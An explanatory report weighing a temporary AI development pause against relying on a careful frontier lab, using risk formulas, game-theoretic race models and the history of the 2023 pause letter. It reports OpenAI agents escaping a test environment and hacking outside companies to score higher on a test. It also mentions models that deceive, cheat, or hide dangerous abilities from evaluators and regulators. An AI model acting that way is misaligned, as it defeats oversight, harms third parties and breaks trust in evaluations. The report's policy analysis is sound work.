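# A temporary AI pause or a careful lab that keeps going: comparing the expected safety of each

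## The two options and how to compare them

An AI pause is a temporary stop to building AI systems more capable than the current best. Supporters want to give safety research time to catch up. Many opponents take the same dangers seriously but expect a pause to fail or come too late. They would rather see a fairly careful company stay among the leaders, so that at least some of the people building the most powerful systems are trying hard to make them safe. Both camps want to lower the chance that AI development ends in disaster but disagree about which option lowers it more.

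### Frontier labs, alignment and speed

Frontier labs, such as those run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Their main input is compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers and electricity they need. A lab can use compute to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, as the economist Li Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Compute used for safety research earns no revenue and adds nothing to the next model's capability, so a more cautious lab gives up some of both.

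Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Developers train a model rather than program its behavior line by line, and training can produce behavior that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents then hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. People worry most about an AI takeover, an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems. Gan reasons that this danger rises with capability, because stronger models are more likely to develop unintended goals and harder to contain.

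Speed affects safety because AI now does much of the work of building AI. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its new code, though people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR's researchers thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Safety researchers therefore have less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Anthropic also acknowledges that the rare misalignment in present models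 could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control of them.

Slowing down helps only if safety research done in the extra time reduces the danger, and nobody has measured how much it does. Gan also separates two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use at all, and it accrues every month. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, so even a pause that works perfectly carries some risk. State hazard does fall as safety knowledge grows.

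### Kinds of pause

A single lab can stop without anyone's permission. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, describes two ways to do this in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A lab can "burn a lead", which means working on safety during the time a follower would need to reach its present capability. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. A lab that burns its lead can pause only for as long as the lead lasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, ABC News reports. A lab that drops out can stop for as long as it likes, but the labs still in the race will continue to create the risk.

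A government can instead order every lab in its territory to stop, which removes the pressure from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about domestic rules but much less hopeful about international ones, because no body has the kind of authority over countries that a government has over companies.

A pause by everyone at the frontier would require labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It would also require verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the limit. Anthropic considers this harder than older arms control problems because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. States might join such a pause freely, or stronger states might impose it through export controls, cyberattacks or harsher measures. Carlsmith treats these as points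 on one scale, because a country's choice to join depends on all the rewards and threats it faces.

Pauses also differ in how they end. The 2023 open letter asked for six months. Other proposals end the pause when a condition is met, which, as Anthropic points out, requires someone to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Carlsmith prefers a standing system of checks to one long stop, so that development moves to each new level of capability only when there is evidence that the level is safe. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, says the available time depends on political will: about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company can use only its own lead.

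A pause may get harder to hold as it goes on, so a longer one is not necessarily better. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that both stop advancing while their chip stocks keep growing. A country that cheats in month 20 has more compute than one that cheats in month 2, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner and its rival has less time to respond.

Pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it, is different from a pause, but news reports often treat the two as the same. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. A lab that holds back releases can still train stronger models and use them to speed up its research.

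### A careful lab under limited oversight

The careful lab is a frontier developer that spends more on safety than its rivals do but still competes with them. Anthropic is the obvious candidate and presents itself as one. It has given outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, roughly the same access as an employee. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company also delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

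All of these measures are voluntary, and the law requires much less. Disclosure laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish summaries of their tests, a safety framework, and an account of each frontier model's capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. In November he was still proposing legislation. Officials do intervene in individual cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities. Both interventions concerned access to finished models, so the lab still decides whether to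 train the next one.

Anyone who relies on the careful lab is therefore relying mostly on its managers' judgment, and Karpf (2026) objects to that in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine but still doubts that the industry should police itself. In *Principles for the AGI race*, Saunders offers managers a partial safeguard against fooling themselves: asking what rule would be good for anyone in a similar position to follow. The test is demanding because the managers of several labs could each sincerely believe that theirs is the careful one.

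"Careful" also only means more careful than rivals, and even the most careful lab can run a large risk. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### The comparison as a formula

In this report, "risk" means the probability that AI development ends in a takeover. Each option can turn out in two ways, and its expected risk is the average of the risks in those two outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

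For an attempt to pause, q is the chance that the pause takes effect in time and holds. R_P is the risk if it does, and R_F is the risk if it fails or leaks:

Risk of trying to pause = q·R_P + (1 − q)·R_F

For reliance on the careful lab, w is the chance that this lab is the first to build AI powerful enough for a takeover to be possible. R_L is the risk if it is first, and R_O is the risk if another developer is:

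Risk of relying on the lab = w·R_L + (1 − w)·R_O

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that R_P is 15%, R_F is 50%, R_L is 30%, R_O is 50% and w is 0.6. Relying on the lab then carries a risk of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%. Trying to pause carries a risk of q × 15% + (1 − q) × 50%, which equals 38% when q is 12/35, or about 34%. Someone who thinks q is higher than that should try to pause, and someone who thinks it is lower should back the lab. For example, the risk of trying to pause is 36% if q is 40%, and about 41% if q is 25%.

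In general, the break-even chance is (R_F − R_lab) / (R_F − R_P), where R_lab is the total risk of relying on the lab (38% in the example). The table shows how this chance changes when R_L or R_F varies and the other invented numbers stay the same.

| Risk if the careful lab is first (R_L) | Break-even q if R_F = 40% | Break-even q if R_F = 50% | Break-even q if R_F = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 51% | 62% |
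| 30% | 8% | 34% | 49% |
| 40% | Pause better at any q | 17% | 36% |

A pause needs a higher chance of success to break even if the lab is safer or if failure would do more harm. R_F has a large effect. With R_L at 30%, cutting R_F from 50% to 40% lowers the break-even chance from 34% to 8%.

The comparison depends heavily on how a pause fails. If campaigners ask for a pause, governments refuse, and the careful lab has carried on in the meantime, the world is back where it was. R_F is then 38%, and any chance of success justifies the attempt. If the careful lab instead stops alone and its rivals pass it, R_F is at least R_O, as the example assumes. It could be higher if chips and methods accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capability at the end, a problem known as overhang. If half of all failures were harmless and the lab lost its lead in the other half, R_F would be 44%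 and the break-even chance about 21%.

The gloomier reading has some theoretical support. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan also models a leading country that restrains its own labs while a rival keeps racing. Two domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before new AI models are allowed to help with research, lowered the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raised the world's. Both rules slowed the leader late in the race, when the follower could catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Gan assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, so the result shows one way one-sided restraint could backfire but provides little evidence of how likely that is.

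Under different assumptions, a pause can look attractive even if it is unlikely to succeed. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The risk of extinction is 50% if one's own country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If we apply the formula to these figures, with extinction in place of takeover, and assume the rival wins if a pause fails, even a country certain to win the race should prefer to try for a pause that has more than a 20% chance of success. This is because, compared with winning, a failed pause raises the risk by only ten points, while a successful one lowers it by forty.

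Carlsmith built the example to make a point about incentives that bears on q. With his figures, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Racing is the better reply to a rival that races, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and holding back can easily be better. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Axios instead calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, so a widespread belief that a pause is hopeless can help prevent one.

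### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats w, R_O and q as fixed, but the careful lab's own conduct can change all three. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading lab can move its rivals toward better practice, because they copy its safety methods and compete for the same recruits. That would lower R_O. Amodei also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which leaves everyone less time. With the invented numbers used earlier, if racing hard raises the lab's chance of being first from 0.4 to 0.6, total risk falls from 42% to 38%. But if the extra speed also adds four percentage points to both R_L and R_O, total risk returns to 42%.

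The lab's conduct may also affect q. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questions the assumption that less cautious developers would take the lead if Anthropic stopped. It raises the possibility that Elon Musk, who has often called superintelligence dangerous, would cooperate once somebody got serious about pausing. Both this possibility and the assumption that nobody would follow are speculative.

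The two options can also be combined. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development across the whole frontier. A careful lab could keep working while governments build those tools. If trying for a pause had no downside for the lab, a 20% chance of success would bring the invented 38% down to about 33%. But a lab racing to keep its lead may persuade its rivals that no pause is coming.

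A pause would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Carlsmith offers a rough way to weigh this delay against the risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year of pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily meet that threshold. Carlsmith worries more that an authority strong enough to hold every country to a pause might abuse its power, and that authoritarian states could get ahead if democracies kept to the pause more faithfully.

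## A mathematical model of a race: whether a careful lab can stay careful

The risk a careful lab runs if it finishes first, R_L in the formula above, depends partly on its rivals, because precautions take time and a lab that takes many of them may lose the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents a simple model of this pressure, and several later models start from it.

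### The model

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the first one affects the outcome. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

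Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A safe win by another team is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, the degree to which a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins as long as the win is safe, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

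### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, because that is its chance of success and success is worth 1. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking when

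s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Anything higher gives the follower a reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader has to limit its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with safety of about 0.4, and would prefer to, because winning would be worth 0.4 to it and letting the leader win only 0.3. The leader could choose total safety if its lead were 0.5, or if enmity fell to 0.2 and the lead stayed the same.

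Δ is the leader's lead divided by the delay that total safety would cause. If total safety would slow a lab down by a year (an invented figure), a three-month lead would be a Δ of 0.25. At the highest level of enmity, a leader in that position runs a 75% risk of disaster. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the risk depends heavily on how long adequate safety work would take.

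### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

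| µ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When every team's capability is public, the risk rises because the best two teams tend to be closer in capability in a larger field. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

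Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how their capabilities compare. Teams that discover they are almost level have to give up nearly all their precautions. Discovering a wide gap improves safety by a smaller amount, because a leader that can already take every precaution gets no safer with a longer lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one being that states compete less when they learn they are far apart.

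### What the model implies for a careful lab and for an agreement

All the teams in this model dislike disaster equally. A leader can be careful if it has a long lead or a rival that doesn't mind losing very much, but good intentions alone do not help it stay ahead.

A careful lab may not need to stay in front, however. Suppose the leader in the example insists on total safety whatever the follower does. The follower then wins with safety just below 0.8, because it has no reason to cut more than it must, and the chance of disaster is about 20% instead of 60%. The leader's expected payoff is about 0.4 either way, so it does no worse by its own values. This is not an equilibrium, because the leader could regain first place by cutting its safety slightly. The follower would cut in reply, and both would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.4.

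So the case for keeping a careful lab in front depends on something the model lacks, such as a rival that fears disaster less or is worse at preventing it. A third team close behind the second would also strengthen the case, because those two would then push each other to be less safe. The model also leaves out Anthropic's "race to the top" argument, that rivals copy a leader's good practice.

An agreement could do better still. If both teams in the example keep a promise of total safety, the leader wins and there is no disaster. But the follower gets 0.5 by keeping the promise and about 0.8 by breaking it, so the agreement needs a good chance of catching cheats and a penalty that outweighs the difference. Alternatively, the leader could make losing less bad for the follower by sharing the benefits. If the leader's win were worth 0.8 to the follower, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.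 Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Enmity in the 2013 model cannot exceed 1, so disaster is never worse for a team than losing the race. Many people think extinction would be far worse than losing, and payoffs that reflect this view can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks, receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both payoffs by c. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates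 has a chance x, below one half, of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then adds an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12. The table shows one country's expected payoff for one cost below 12 and one above.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 5 | Payoff if c = 20 |
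|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| This country accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| This country holds back alone | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

When the cost is 5, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 65, when they could have had 70 by both holding back. When the cost is 20, a country should do whatever it expects its rival to do.

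A philosophy teacher reaches a similar result in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 1/(1 + k), which is 10% when k is 9. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. One commenter objected that leaders may value winning more than the argument assumes, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

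In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual argument against pausing, which is that China would not pause. Axios quotes him on why this matters: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." If China will race whatever happens, racing is the better reply in both games. In a stag hunt, though, predicting that the other side will race can be self-fulfilling. Verification is valuable in that game because each side mainly needs to know that the other has stopped.

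A long lead makes it easier for the leader to pause but harder to get the follower to pause too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2013 model so that a catastrophe can be worse than winning is good. Each country either pauses or races, and a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For a winner-take-all race in which small leads matter a lot (uncertainty of 0.1 on the paper's scale), its formulas imply that two level countries can sustain a joint pause if both think catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a country gains by racing, it will pause even against a racing rival once that ratio reaches about 1.4, but the follower will keep racing until the ratio reaches about 3.6.

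*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from human participants. Those who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those behind had stronger reasons to take risks. Participants' general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers accounted for race position and earlier moves. However, they were not running AI labs, and the risks they took were mainly to themselves.

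### Later models

The 2013 model has one round. Teams cannot punish cheating or learn more about safety as they go. The model also leaves out government intervention and theft of a team's work. A rival that stole the leader's AI system would erase Δ, the advantage that lets the leader take precautions without falling behind.

Abraham and colleagues add repeated choices, with two countries choosing again in every round until AGI arrives. If careful development brings better returns before AGI arrives, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. An agreement would therefore be harder to keep as AGI came closer.

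Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, g, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant while capability is ahead of safety:

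- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g, the speed of safety research, rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is level with safety research slows to match its speed and lets the follower catch up, and then both firms advance together. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down too. But if safety research is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it, so it keeps racing.

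Fudenberg and Koh also qualify the 2013 result about information. In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from cheating by threatening to race forever in response, but only if firms discover cheating quickly. A firm that can hide a new model inside the company for long enough can build a lead large enough to make cheating worthwhile. An agreement to slow down therefore usually needs openness, even though secrecy may reduce the pressure to cut corners when there is no agreement.

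*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both safety learning and a rule that binds every lab. Three labs choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard, the total danger over time, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the labs would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates.

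| What the labs do | Months to get through the most dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 | 75% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

Gan's numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs spend half their compute on capability research. With a starting risk of 25%, the unlimited common rule still helps, but the gain shrinks to 21 percentage points. If safety research made no progress, the labs would not slow down, with or without the rule.

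Requiring more safety work without limiting speed achieves less. When Gan raises the share of compute every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%.

If one lab alone slows to the pace of the unlimited rule, its rivals cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. In Gan's model of two rival countries, by contrast, one-sided restraint could raise the world's risk. The rivals' reaction is uncertain even among domestic labs. If the prize were smaller, a modest slowdown by one lab would lead the others to speed up.

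## The six-month pause proposed in 2023

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose it.

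Labs could keep refining their existing models during the pause. The signers wanted them to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power and fund safety research. That was a lot to do in six months. Fortune (2023) also noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

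### Who signed, and what followed

Elon Musk was an early signer. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He objected more to the proposed pause than to the warning about AI's dangers, and two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Fortune (2023) reported.

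No lab paused. Six months later, the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), and in Gizmodo's view (2023) it had sped up. A pause might not have changed OpenAI's plans. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that in May Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI did not plan to start training GPT-5 within the next six months. Google was building its Gemini model at the time, so a pause that both companies kept could have delayed Gemini without delaying GPT-5.

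Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said afterward that an immediate pause had never seemed likely. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the main goal was to make people feel safe to discuss slowing down. The letter came closer to that goal. Axios credits it with making fears about AI more respectable, in the same months that the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies and Britain prepared a summit on frontier AI. The investor Reid Hoffman told Axios that the letter had also reduced its authors' credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need.

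In terms of the earlier formula, the proposal's failure was close to harmless, because nobody stopped and so no careful lab lost its place. The failure is evidence that q, the chance of getting a pause, was very low in 2023, but not about what happens when a pause takes effect. On that question there are only arguments, many of them from a debate later in 2023 among people who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous.

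Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of the AI pause debate, reports that the organizers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Many participants had signed the letter calling for one, but as a compromise between the policies they really wanted. Most people thought labs needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
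|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Labs stop for a fixed time | The danger returns when the time runs out |
| Surgical pause | Leading labs stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less than their lead | Nobody knows when that point will come or how long the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier work stops until a regulator can check new models | A deceptive model might fool the regulator |
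| Total stop | Governments halt frontier work for as long as they can | Better chips and methods make it ever harder to enforce |

### Overhang

When a pause ends, overhang could cause capability to jump most of the way to where it would have been without the pause. Safety researchers would then have perhaps weeks to study a level of capability that they would otherwise have studied for months.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a limit on AI development leads to a sudden jump in capabilities only if two conditions hold. Labs must be able to catch up with the old trend, but they might only resume progress at the old speed. The limit must also end suddenly, or labs must find a way around it. Full catch-up is unlikely because labs learn from each training run how to do the next, and because new models bring in the revenue, investment and staff needed for later ones.

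The length of a pause also affects how much larger training runs could be when it ends. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows by about 15% in six months and 16-fold in ten years. Labs' budgets have grown much faster. The compute behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, roughly doubling every six months. If a lab saved all that growth during the six-month pause proposed in 2023, its next training run could be about twice as large as before. That is a noticeable jump, but much smaller than a pause of several years could produce.

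These figures assume that hardware would keep improving as usual. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger doubts this, because AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. A ban would shrink their orders, drive away investors and send talented people into other fields. Heninger looked at several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up rapidly.

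The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and records rose very fast for two years, though they did not quite return to the old trend. Hardly any jet engines go into record-breaking cars, so the pause in records did not slow the engines' development. AI makes up much of the demand for the technology it relies on, so a pause would slow that technology too. Heninger therefore expects AI progress after a pause to resume at a similar or slower rate.

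The search is useful evidence against treating a jump as the default, but a reader of AI Impacts raised the good objection that other technologies may be a poor guide to AI. Most technologies advance mainly through research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mostly on compute, which could keep getting cheaper during a pause.

Better methods are the other part of an overhang, and they may also depend on compute. By one estimate, new methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of those methods on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. The largest change was from an older type of network to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and its benefit grew with scale. Transformers were about 8 times as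 efficient as the older networks at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Two changes whose value depends on scale accounted for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured logarithmically. They extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the exact share is uncertain.

If this pattern holds, a ban on larger training runs would also slow progress in methods, since researchers could not test new ideas at the scale where they help most. But any such method they did find would deliver most of its benefit at once when the ban ended. This part of the worry has grown since 2023, when people had to do nearly all the research themselves. Existing models now write most of Anthropic's code and would still be available to help during a pause on training.

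In an example from Gan, a pause lowers the risk even though capability jumps afterward. A lab's compute doubles every six months, and without a pause it has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. The lab instead pauses for a year at the start and learns nothing about safety. Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because the model in use is still fairly weak. Afterward the lab has more compute, so it moves through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time with each dangerous model, which cuts the hazard by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 70%. However, Gan assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends only on how far capability rises. People who worry about overhang think a fast rise is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, and if they are right, this reduction could disappear.

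Governments could also lift a pause in steps, for example by gradually raising a ceiling on training compute. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so after a year's pause a lab could match its old speed with one eighth of its compute in capability research instead of one half. A research compute cap, which limits the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research, could hold the lab to one eighth. In the scenario, a year's pause devoted to safety research and followed by this cap cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If a similar pause starts six weeks later and the lab then returns to using half its compute for capability research, the chance is 20%. Most of the benefit in both cases comes from the safety research, and Gan had to assume how productive that would be.

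*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post, notes that people who raise overhang often leave it unclear whether they think it makes a pause harmful or only less helpful than it seems. The evidence here mostly supports the view that it makes a pause less helpful, because a short pause creates a small overhang and a gradual end can spread out a large one. Overhang would make a pause harmful only if the pause were long and collapsed suddenly.

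### Studying weaker models

Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. In Belrose's view, researchers before such models existed had theorized without experiments, and their theories still misled the field. According to Astral Codex Ten, another participant, Daniel Filan, defended some of this early work, and the long argument ended roughly with the view that the work's theory had held up better than its practical predictions.

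In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought instead that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of the day, and that it was hard to rule out catastrophic risk from models only modestly larger. Amodei sided with Belrose on the first point in September 2026, writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei added that today's models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, and that researchers can learn a great deal from them.

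Whether or not this objection was right in 2023, it has weakened more than any other since. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study directly, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they escaped their test environment. Belrose's optimism now looks less justified for the same reason. Belrose took labs' success in making chatbots behave as a sign that alignment was going well, while others in the debate warned that a model could behave well toward the people who control it and still have different goals. The escape shows that chatbots' good behavior was weak evidence of how agents would behave, though it doesn't prove the warning right.

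The signers also wanted regulators, auditors and a way to track computing power. The objection didn't apply to these, because they would have been useful however weak the models were. The United States still has no law that lets the government block a dangerous training run.

During the debate, an anonymous researcher at a major lab proposed avoiding this problem with a conditional pause, which would begin only when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and continuing to run. Researchers would then have stronger models to study during the pause, and it would come closer to when it might help most. It would also be shorter than a pause that started earlier and ended on the same date, so less hardware would accumulate. But safety would depend on the tests, and the pause would start too late if a model hid a dangerous ability or gained one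 between two rounds of testing.

### Who would actually stop

Belrose also expected a pause to move AI development to worse places. Labs in countries that had paused might work illegally on computers abroad. The least cautious researchers would join labs in countries that had not paused, some of them remotely. The governments of those countries would encourage investment in AI to get ahead. Something similar could happen within one country if the pause were voluntary, because the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to take part.

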